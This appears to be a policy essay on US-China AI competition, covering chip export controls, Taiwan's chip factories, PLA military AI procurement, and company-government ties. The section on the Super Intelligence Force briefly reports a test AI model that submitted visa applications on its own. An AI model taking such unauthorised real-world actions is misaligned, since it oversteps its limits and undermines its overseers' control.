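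Anthropic replies that China wanted its own chips anyway, since Beijing's main chip programmes, such as its national chip fund and Made in China 2025, began years before the controls. It says China still struggles to make advanced chips, and cites a forecast that Huawei's total output of computing power will be only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Feith (2026) compared individual chips in testimony to the Senate banking committee, and found that Nvidia's best were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

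Chinese executives seem to agree. One at a large cloud company called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's own efforts. Anthropic discounts Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile, on the grounds that the officials want to influence American policy. The executive had a motive too, since his company wants the chips. The effort that goes into getting around the controls is stronger evidence that they matter than anything said to reporters. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models in data centres in Southeast Asia.

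The size of the effect is harder to judge. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. The United States has nearly that advantage, yet its models are only months ahead. Either computing power matters less than the estimate implies, or Chinese companies make up much of the difference by copying, renting and smuggling. Anthropic favours the second explanation, which is why it thinks enforcement could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months.

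Export controls may look better over three years than over fifteen. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to change national power, the controls will have given China time to build a chip industry that later controls cannot restrict. How much that matters depends on China's aims. With its own chip industry, China might be no great danger after the Taiwan dispute was over if Taiwan was all it wanted, but it would be much harder to restrain for decades if it wanted to dominate Asia. People who think China is expansionist therefore have the most to gain from controls if AI matures quickly, and the most to lose if it does not.

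### A closing window

Anthropic writes of a "window of opportunity" to lock in an American lead. Bauschard worries that Beijing might see the same window closing and act against Taiwan or American laboratories first. Whether that is likely depends on how Chinese leaders would weigh the consequences.

The argument depends on both how likely Chinese leaders think a lasting and decisive American advantage is and how much they expect to lose from it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see a 30% chance of such an advantage and would count it as a loss of 100. Sabotage or a blockade would have a 50% chance of preventing it, but they would lose 40 through retaliation and reduced trade. Acting would reduce their expected loss from an American advantage by 0.3 × 0.5 × 100, or 15, so they wait. If a growing American lead raises the chance to 90%, the reduction is 45, and they act. But if they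 thought Washington would use its advantage mildly, so that the loss was only 30, the reduction would be 13.5 and they would wait even at 90%.

This calculation includes Beijing's view of American intentions but not whether China is expansionist, and Americans have given Beijing some cause for alarm. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up competition than having to "fight a superior foe". Amodei meant this as a route to peace and proposed sharing AI's benefits with countries that joined, but a Chinese official could easily read it as a plan to end CCP rule.

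Countries that saw their position getting worse have sometimes attacked and sometimes held back. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off the oil on which Japan depended. Japan, whose naval planners thought its reserves would last about two years, attacked in December. Fravel's record of China's disputes also suggests that Beijing has tended to fight when it thought its position was getting worse. But when the United States alone had atomic bombs, from 1945 to 1949, Stalin did not attack to end the monopoly and instead built his own bomb from stolen designs.

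In AI, too, Beijing would probably respond to an American lead first with theft and faster development, because war would do China far more harm. A more violent response would require Chinese leaders to believe that AGI was both close and decisive. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI but wanted AI as a general-purpose technology for many industries. Leaders who think of AI that way would be unlikely to start a war over it. But the party press now discusses an intelligence explosion, so the danger may be growing. That danger is a good reason for Washington to combine a lead with reassurance about how it would use it. Giving up the lead would be a poor response, since an American government that expected a permanent Chinese advantage would also be tempted to attack.

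### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan gives the United States a reason to fear even a China with limited aims, because the American lead in computing power depends on factories there and Beijing claims the island as its territory. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's best chips and most of the world's other advanced ones. It has opened factories in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan. Astral Codex Ten credits TSMC for much of the American advantage in computing power, and Anthropic counts it among the companies that created the lead.

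A war over Taiwan would probably stop TSMC's factories there even if China won. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. The United States would keep the chips it already had, but its proportional lead would begin to shrink. In an invented example, the United States starts with nine units of computing power and China with one. After a war, factories outside Taiwan add one unit a year for the United States, and China's own factories add half a unit a year. Four years later the United States has 13 units and China has three, so the ratio has fallen to about four to one.

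Anthropic's case oddly leaves out China's aims towards Taiwan. Scholars who disagree about most of China's other intentions agree that Beijing wants the island, and no other Chinese aim threatens the American lead in AI as directly.

Export controls may also affect the risk of war. In a 2001 book, the journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield" because a war would hurt everyone who relied on it, including China. Cutting Chinese companies off from Taiwan's best chips gives China less to lose from a war. But the chip industry was probably never the main thing deterring Beijing, which shelled Taiwanese islands in 1954 and 1958, long before Taiwan made chips. China also still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan. McFaul (2026), in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China*, recommends selective decoupling from China and warns that trying to split up the chip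 industry would hurt both Taiwanese and American firms.

### The official reasons

The American government has justified its controls much as Anthropic does. When the Commerce Department announced the 2022 rules, it argued that China used advanced chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. That autumn Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such chips. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which is critical of the controls, describes how officials moved from worrying about misuse of AI in general to worrying that China might reach AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Officials usually state claim 3 in this way, with much alarm and little detail about what Beijing would do.

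The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, 2026, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*). Until then, American law restricted the sale of advanced chips to China but not their use by Chinese companies over the internet, so Alibaba and ByteDance could train models in Southeast Asia. A rule aimed at Chinese companies in general makes sense only if Washington sees their progress as dangerous whether or not they work for the PLA.

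Congress may go further. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco) describes three bills that senators are adding to the annual defence bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign adversaries, the Chip Security Act would require mechanisms that detect smuggling, and the MATCH Act would stop China from getting chip-making equipment through other countries. Amodei supports all three. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* lists a fourth pending bill, on remote access. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised inquiries into Nvidia and chips.

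Lawmakers often state China's hostility as a premise. At an event in June, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called American chips the "keystone in this archway", according to Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026). *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that American officials cast the United States as a superhero and China as a supervillain. Some hearings have examined China's aims properly. In 2025 a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) that China has "a grand strategy to displace U.S.-led order" and wants to make the world depend on its supply chains. The narrower aim of keeping the best chips from an army that might attack Taiwan would be reason enough for most of what the three bills do.

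### What each reading implies for policy

| Policy | If China's aims stop at its present claims | If they reach further | What matters besides aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Weaken the PLA in a war over Taiwan, but strengthen Beijing's belief in containment | Delay a lead that China would use more widely, but speed up its independence | How soon AI changes military power |
| Slowing American AI | Could safely go beyond the lead, unless a Chinese lead would decide a war over Taiwan | Safe only within the lead | The risk of losing control of AI |
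| Verified agreement | Beijing could live with lasting equality | Beijing might sign out of fear, and would cheat if it could | Whether inspectors would catch cheating |

The case for slowing down depends most on how China's intentions are read, and the case for an agreement depends on it least, provided that inspectors can verify compliance. Even an expansionist government has reason to accept limits if it fears an uncontrollable AI or an American monopoly on AI. The Soviet Union signed its first arms limitation treaty with the United States in 1972, when few Americans thought its aims were modest. Both sides could check missile launchers by satellite, but AI models cannot be checked from space.

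Supporters of an agreement disagree about how to get one. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes starting small, by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research in the official dialogue. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) calls for Washington to secure reciprocal Chinese restraint. Anthropic thinks talks go best when the United States is far ahead. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently second, and that Washington should use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal.

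Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted in the Global Times, calls it contradictory to ask China for cooperation while trying to hold it back. Rivals often do both, as Washington and Moscow did in the 1970s. But export controls can make a deal harder to verify. Ding notes that one promising method is to build verification into the chips, and tighter controls would make Beijing less willing to cooperate on that. If China made all its own chips, it could also leave the mechanism out.

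Each side's willingness to make a deal depends on what it expects to happen without one. A freeze at present levels would leave China behind, so Beijing would refuse it if it expected to catch up. If it expected the gap to grow, as it might, judging by Feith's figures, a freeze would be the best offer available. Tighter controls could therefore persuade Beijing to negotiate, but only if its leaders believed that Washington would honour the freeze rather than use it to pull further ahead.

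## Readings of China in arguments for military AI and for ties between AI companies and government

One official reason for the chip controls is that the PLA would use advanced chips to build weapons and speed up its decisions. Outsiders know a fair amount about this ambition because the PLA publicly advertises for suppliers. Americans cite the ambition when they argue for military AI of their own, and some also cite it to argue that AI companies should work more closely with the government.

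### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese military planners describe modernisation as three overlapping stages: mechanization (modern machinery), informatization (networks and data) and intelligentization (AI and related technologies). In 2017 Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. The doctrine treats war as a contest between networks, so the PLA would first strike the sensors, communications and command posts that connect an enemy's forces, using AI to find the weak points. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, notes that the PLA has published no official guidance on intelligentized warfare and keeps the term vague on purpose.

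The PLA's requests to suppliers are much more specific. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 that were published in 2023 and 2024, concentrating on systems for command, surveillance and targeting. One was for software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for algorithms to identify submarines from sonar data, work out a satellite's orbit, or predict social unrest from news and social media. The researchers found a persistent emphasis on countering American strengths at sea and in space.

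Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets, many had deadlines three to six months away, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers think the PLA is trying out many ideas and expects some to fail. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from their institute, CSET at Georgetown University, supports this with a count of 2,857 AI contracts over the same two years. These went to 1,560 organisations, an average of fewer than two each.

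Some newer notices name DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens in six months that called for tools built on its models. The PLA's platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, or several million over that period. Reuters found about a dozen such tenders from PLA-affiliated organisations in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and described projects for robot dogs that work in packs and drone swarms that track targets on their own. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command clusters of unmanned vehicles. A request is weaker evidence than the purchase that Anthropic described in its *2028* paper, because the PLA may never have received a working system. In *Artificial Eyes*, the security company Recorded Future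 thought it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, but relied on a Chinese contractor's claim to have supplied such a model.

A State Department spokesperson went further, telling Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, as The Jerusalem Post reported. The notices do not show that the company was willing, because DeepSeek publishes its models and a PLA contractor can download one without asking.

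Chinese specialists have doubts about military AI. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on the subject from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. The writers, mostly officers, defence engineers and academics, worried about poor data, weak testing, networks that might fail in intense combat, and AI that commanders could not trust. Some warned that an untrustworthy system might kill civilians, fire on Chinese troops or escalate a war. Censorship discourages such candour, so the published doubts deserve some weight. But some of the writers may not have known about the PLA's best systems, and the articles predate the models the PLA now wants to use. Similar worries about reliability, data and talent appear in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from the American research institute NBR.

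### Why a deterrent force and an invasion force buy the same systems

Procurement notices are good evidence of what parts of the PLA wanted in a given year, but Probasco and colleagues stress that the notices do not show whether anyone delivered a working system or whether troops use it. Secret programmes are missing, and the researchers left most robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later studies. The Chinese term for "target detection" in the notices also covers ordinary object detection, so a request about satellites may concern watching them rather than attacking them.

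The notices are even weaker evidence of China's aims, because most of the military systems in the study would be useful whether China planned an invasion or only wanted to deter an attack.

| What the PLA asked for | Use in deterring an attack on China | Use in invading Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds submarines | Keeps American submarines away from the coast | Protects the landing fleet |
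| Ship tracking that combines many sensors | Gives warning of an approaching carrier | Helps missiles hit carriers coming to Taiwan's aid |
| Software that works out satellite orbits | Helps China hide its forces when satellites pass over | Helps China blind American forces at the start |
| A system for making deepfakes | Confuses an attacker's troops | Spreads false news of a surrender |

The evidence in each row is about as likely if China wants only Taiwan as if it has wider aims. The PLA's focus on American ships and satellites shows that it is preparing to fight the United States, but China would have to do that even if it wanted only Taiwan, since American forces might defend the island.

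Other PLA requests would be better evidence of China's intentions. An army that expected to occupy Taiwan would have a use for speech recognition for Taiwanese Hokkien, combined with databases of the island's police and officials. A navy with wider aims would have a use for sensors tuned to the waters around Indonesia or Hawaii. The PLA could have made such requests in secret. Probasco and colleagues do describe tools for controlling people China already rules, including portable deepfake equipment for Tibet.

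They also raise a problem for anyone hoping to reassure Beijing. Several requests were for AI that reads public news and forecasts political events for decision-makers. If Chinese leaders came to rely on such systems, they would learn of a costly signal from Washington partly through an AI summary, and American diplomats would not know how the system weighted the information.

### The case for American military AI

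In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". His main claim about rivals was that "competitors" use AI and autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". He named no country, but CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links his wider AI agenda to keeping technological dominance over China.

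Much of the case for military AI doesn't depend on any reading of China's intentions. Any army wants to analyse satellite images faster and predict which engine will fail next. Both the irredentist and the expansionist readings allow for a war over Taiwan, and that possibility is enough to justify wanting AI that can find ships and shoot down missiles quickly. Probasco and colleagues add an argument about capabilities, that the PLA may put AI to better use even if American companies have the best models. An enduring advantage over every adversary is a larger goal, and it makes sense only if a rival with equally good AI would be intolerable.

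The charge about civil liberties is easy to support, since China's security agencies use AI to control people in Xinjiang. The charge about human oversight is harder to judge. Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were for finding, identifying and tracking targets, which come before the decision to fire. They also found that the PLA wants AI to make up for officers whose judgment its leaders doubt. NBR's analysts think corruption at the top might lead the leadership to use AI in command to bypass disloyal generals. A database kept by the think tank CSIS records the removal of more than 100 senior officers. Because the Communist Party has so little trust in its generals, it might replace some of their judgment with a machine's, but it would probably still want its own people to decide when to fire.

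### "They will do it anyway"

A common argument about autonomous weapons is that, whatever the United States does, China will let machines choose and attack targets without human approval, so American forces must be free to do the same. The argument relies on a prediction about how China's military will fight, which someone can accept even if they think China's only territorial aim is Taiwan.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would lose nothing if both sides kept humans in control, 30 if both gave up human control, 50 if only China did, and 10, through accidents and the alarm it caused, if only the United States did. Giving up human control is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will. At 40%, the expected loss is 20 from keeping control and 18 from giving it up. But if the American decision itself raised the chance that China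 would follow from 40% to 80%, the expected loss from giving up control would be 26, more than the 20 from keeping it. The argument that China will give up human control anyway therefore depends on Beijing's choice being independent of Washington's.

The figure of 50 is also questionable. Machines have a large advantage where seconds count, as in shooting down missiles, and navies have let them do this for decades. In choosing targets for a bombing campaign, a short delay for approval matters less, and a system that misidentifies targets may hit its own side, as the Chinese authors Bresnick cites feared.

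If Trump and Xi did agree at their November summit in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, as Bessent said, Beijing's choice may depend partly on Washington's after all. But outsiders could not check whether either army was complying, so the statement should lower the 40% estimate only a little.

American conduct looks much the same from China. In September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Less than two weeks after the summit, officials were working to near-term deadlines for setting it up (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Chinese officer could cite the planned command as proof that the Americans will pursue autonomous warfare anyway.

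The command and the promise are compatible, largely because their terms are loosely defined. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's main directive on them has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but not that a person approve each shot. In his June memorandum, Trump told the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days.

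### A national project and its rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early and influential case for joining AI companies to the state in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of building superintelligence in what he called "The Project", with the leading companies joining more or less voluntarily and their core researchers moving to a secure site. He expected Beijing to recognize the importance of AGI, try to steal American models and mount an enormous effort of its own, and he wrote that "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first."

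These are strong versions of the claims that China will race for AGI and would use a lead to coerce others. Part of Aschenbrenner's case does not depend on them. He thought that startups could not protect such models from foreign spies, and that no private chief executive should hold so much power outside a military chain of command and constitutional checks. A company with superintelligence would endanger Americans even if China did not exist. But without the claims about China, his case would lose its urgency, and the government could take its time and might decide that regulation was enough. By December 2026 his forecast about Beijing had come only partly true, since the Chinese state was not known to have started such an effort.

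In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence as an alternative to a Manhattan Project for AI. They objected that such a project assumes rivals would wait quietly while the United States gained permanent dominance. They thought a government in China's position would be more likely to sabotage the project, by hacking it or, at the extreme, by attacking its data centres. They called this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and wanted governments to use it as a deterrent, so that neither side would race ahead. They still wanted the United States to build AI-guided weapons and make more of its own chips.

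Their proposal assumes very little about China's leaders, only that they want to survive and would rather commit sabotage than submit. It would work the same way whether or not China had designs on the Philippines. But it also assumes that Chinese leaders believe superintelligence would be decisive and can tell when an American laboratory is close to it. Leaders who saw AI mainly as a tool for industry would be unlikely to threaten sabotage.

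### Pledges, contracts and a task force

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They did not name China or attribute any plan to it. Google also had a commercial reason to drop the pledge, even without a rival country, since defence work pays and its competitors were already doing it.

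Later in 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The official in charge spoke of keeping a strategic advantage over "our adversaries". In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The Pentagon might well have signed all of these deals even without a particular adversary in mind.

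Anthropic and the Pentagon assessed China in nearly the same way, but this did not settle their dispute in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. Amodei wrote that AI was needed to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" but that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told CBS News that the United States had to be prepared for what China was doing.

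When Amodei still refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign enemy could exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order.

Michael's point about China is relevant to autonomous weapons only if the models work well enough to use, which Amodei denied. It is not relevant to the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's better argument was that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the country fights, and this argument would be just as strong if China were friendly. Trump's June memorandum made that argument policy. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable a military AI system or block its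 use, so the policy now treats a company that can switch off its own model as a danger, as it does a foreign enemy.

In October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose includes ensuring that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). As reported in Fortune, the announcement named no rival. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then commissioned a report on AI risks and warned companies not to delay in telling the government about incidents, but did not discuss new rules. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which a government would want to know about regardless of what China was doing. The task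 force also differs greatly from Aschenbrenner's Project, because the companies keep their models and staff.

### What closer ties could cost

One objection is that closer ties remove outside checks. Because they were outside the state, Google's employees in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026 could refuse work they thought wrong. Under the June memorandum, agencies must cancel contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with limited exceptions. EPIC, a privacy group, objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that Trump also revoked a Biden memorandum that had stressed human rights and civil liberties. The government can end up checking itself. Michael, who argued with Anthropic over limits on military use, will also build the system through which AI companies report incidents to the government. Secrecy would make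 matters worse, because if the fear behind a classified programme turned out to be mistaken, few of its staff might hear of it, as happened in the Manhattan Project.

A company's refusal is a fragile check, however, because another company can take the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night that Anthropic's talks collapsed. Refusal is also an odd check in a democracy, since Amodei is not an elected official. Legal limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would not depend on one executive's conscience, and they would bind every company and every administration.

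Concentration of power becomes a more serious worry as AI becomes more capable. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and that AI could do their work. Anthropic gives the same reason for fearing the CCP's use of AI, and the reason applies to any government. Aschenbrenner argues that American courts, elections and military law would restrain a national project better than a board of directors restrains a company. That is probably true today, but part of the restraint comes from officers who can refuse an unlawful order, and a national project would produce systems that could replace them.

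Closer ties between AI companies and the US government could also provoke the Chinese military AI programme that Americans fear. American officials have long criticised China's military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies into defence work. Trump's memorandum calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry", which Chinese planners could easily see as an American version of the same policy. PLA writers have reacted to American plans before, taking up military AI after the Pentagon announced its Third Offset strategy.

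The harm done by provoking China depends on what China would have done otherwise. The PLA has been trying to buy AI for years, so a few more contracts between the Pentagon and American companies will probably change little in Beijing. But an American national project to build superintelligence would give China's leaders their best reason yet to start one of their own.

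## Whether the Chinese AI threat is being inflated

Several of the people who argue for military AI and closer ties with the government also run companies that would win the contracts. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that they are exaggerating. Since inflating a threat means going beyond the evidence, the main test is whether the published evidence supports the claim. When that evidence is unclear, it also helps to check whether people revise the claim when contrary evidence appears, whether they gain from being believed, and whether dissenters get a hearing.

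### Claims and the published evidence

Claims about Chinese AI vary widely in how much evidence supports them. One of the best supported is that Chinese models are nearly as good as the best American ones. Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, reports in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Anyone can also check the quality of Chinese models by downloading one and testing it.

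There is much less evidence that the Chinese state is racing to build AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI news site Transformer, cites the New Yorker's report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Nine years later, no such project is publicly known. China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions AGI but commits the country only to "explore development paths" towards it.

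OpenAI (2025) mixed supported and unsupported claims in a March submission to the White House. It wrote that the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030", which is a dramatic but fair description of China's 2017 plan. It also called DeepSeek "state-controlled" without giving evidence. It noted that Chinese law can require DeepSeek to hand over users' data, but the state has that power over Chinese companies in general.

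Other claims are hard to check. In a letter to Trump in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, wrote that China's government outspent the American government "by about 10 times" on putting AI to use. The letter, published by Scale AI, gives no source for the figure, and the comparison leaves out private spending, which is far larger in the United States. At a White House event that July, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called the consequences of losing the race "unthinkable", according to Fortune (2025). This is a strong form of the claim that China would use a lead to coerce others, but Sacks did not describe what China would do.

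### The DeepSeek panic

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week it had the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as the BBC's *China's DeepSeek AI shakes industry and dents America's swagger* reported. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, repeated the comparison there. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell almost 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, according to Kahn (2025). Commentators said that a Chinese company had matched the best American models for $5.6 million, that cheap models would reduce demand for chips, and that export controls had failed.

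The claim about quality was roughly right. Even OpenAI, which was using DeepSeek to argue that the American lead was shrinking, judged R1 to be "at best on par with several US models". Chinese laboratories have since stayed within months of the frontier.

The claim about cost was misleading. The $5.6 million covered the final training run of V3, the base model for R1, but not the earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had said so in its technical report, so the exaggeration came mostly from others. In September 2025 the company disclosed in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. DeepSeek was still efficient, but many people had compared the cost of one training run with the total budgets of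 American companies.

Investors were also wrong to expect a collapse in AI spending. A year later, *DeepSought* (Siegler, 2026) called the episode "more of a hiccup", though also partly a wake-up call.

The evidence on export controls supported neither side well. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened so it could sell them in China under the first American controls. Nvidia says it delivered them before Washington restricted the H800 too. R1 therefore showed what a good laboratory could do with legally bought chips, but it provides little evidence about whether stricter controls would work.

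Officials nevertheless treated R1 as proof of what they already believed. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how the American government, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. American officials took it as evidence that the export controls were leaking and that more were needed. Xinhua, China's state news agency, took it as evidence that the blockade had failed. American officials also argued that efficient Chinese models were a reason to build data centres and power supply faster. That could be correct, since people often use more of something when it gets cheaper, but the officials would presumably have recommended the same thing if the Chinese model had been very expensive.

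The meaning of "winning" has also changed. Transformer reports that for Biden's officials it came to mean reaching AGI first. Under Trump, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. The administration then allowed Nvidia to resume sales of one of its weaker chips to China. Both administrations spoke of a race with China, but they disagreed about its goal and, in part, about whether to sell China chips. When a claim can justify opposite policies, the fact that people still believe it is only weak evidence that it has held up to scrutiny.

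### What companies asked for

Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg cited competition from China when discussing regulation as early as April 2018, when he testified after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. Zuckerberg supported clearer privacy explanations, more user control and special consent for face recognition, but added that American companies had to be able to innovate in such areas "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to the U.S. Senate record. His position was milder than Transformer's summary suggests, since he accepted a consent rule in the same sentence, and he was talking about commercial rivals rather than what the CCP wanted.

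Facebook had been trying to enter the Chinese market not long before the 2018 warning. At a later hearing, a senator accused Zuckerberg of having worked "hand in glove" with the CCP for years, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. Facebook's attempt suggests that Zuckerberg did not regard the Chinese government as too dangerous to do business with. It does not show that the warning was insincere, because someone can want to sell in a country and still worry about its companies.

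Wang was asking for more than lighter rules. He announced his letter to Trump in a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post on 21 January 2025, which read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War" (first reported in Albergotti (2025), *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In the letter Wang, whose company Scale AI sells data, complained that the government spent about 90% of its AI investment on algorithms and neglected computing power and data. He asked for more spending on putting AI to use, for federal agencies to make their data ready for AI by 2027, and for cheap energy. He also wanted the government's standards institute to develop safety tests, and he offered Scale as "a partner". The Japan Times reported that by April he was urging Congress to create a national AI data reserve and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

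In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* compared several companies' replies. Three of them cited DeepSeek to support quite different requests.

| Company | Argument about China | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chinese developers will train on copyrighted work whatever the law says | A right to train on copyrighted work |
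| Meta | Limits on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard | No export controls on open models |
| Anthropic | R1 answered most questions about making biological weapons | Government capacity to test models |

OpenAI also asked Washington to protect companies from state laws on the security of advanced models, arguing that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In return, companies would cooperate with the government voluntarily. Platformer points out that OpenAI and Meta had lobbied for their policies before anyone had heard of DeepSeek, so DeepSeek cannot have been their original reason. Anthropic's request was less obviously self-serving because it would have brought more scrutiny of its own models as well as foreign ones.

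These companies would have had reason to warn about China whether or not the danger was real, so their warnings are weak evidence either way, though they may still be true. Wang wrote that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were, and within a week it was clear that he was about right. Stanford HAI, a university institute that sells no models, joined two other Stanford groups in arguing, much as Meta did, that restricting open models would weaken the United States without slowing China much.

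Arguments that cite the Chinese threat are often weaker at justifying the requested policy than at describing the threat. OpenAI wrote that without a right to train on copyrighted work "the race for AI is effectively over", but it did not estimate how much licensing that work would cost or how much this would slow American companies. Abiri argues that even if the rivalry is real, deregulation would not make the United States safer, because rivals catch up within months and a country that gives up safety rules gains only a brief lead. But a short lead is also easy to lose, which can be a reason to deregulate. To choose between these arguments, Congress would need to know how long a particular rule would delay a particular model, and the companies mostly haven't provided this information.

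Companies and investors have also spent heavily to promote the argument to voters. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website with the warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. That August Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million and opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

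### Interests that push the other way

Nvidia gains if Washington worries less about China. It called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology. An industry council that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also resisted tighter controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how the resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip angered Washington's national security experts. A company's products are therefore often a better predictor of its view of the Chinese threat than its knowledge of China.

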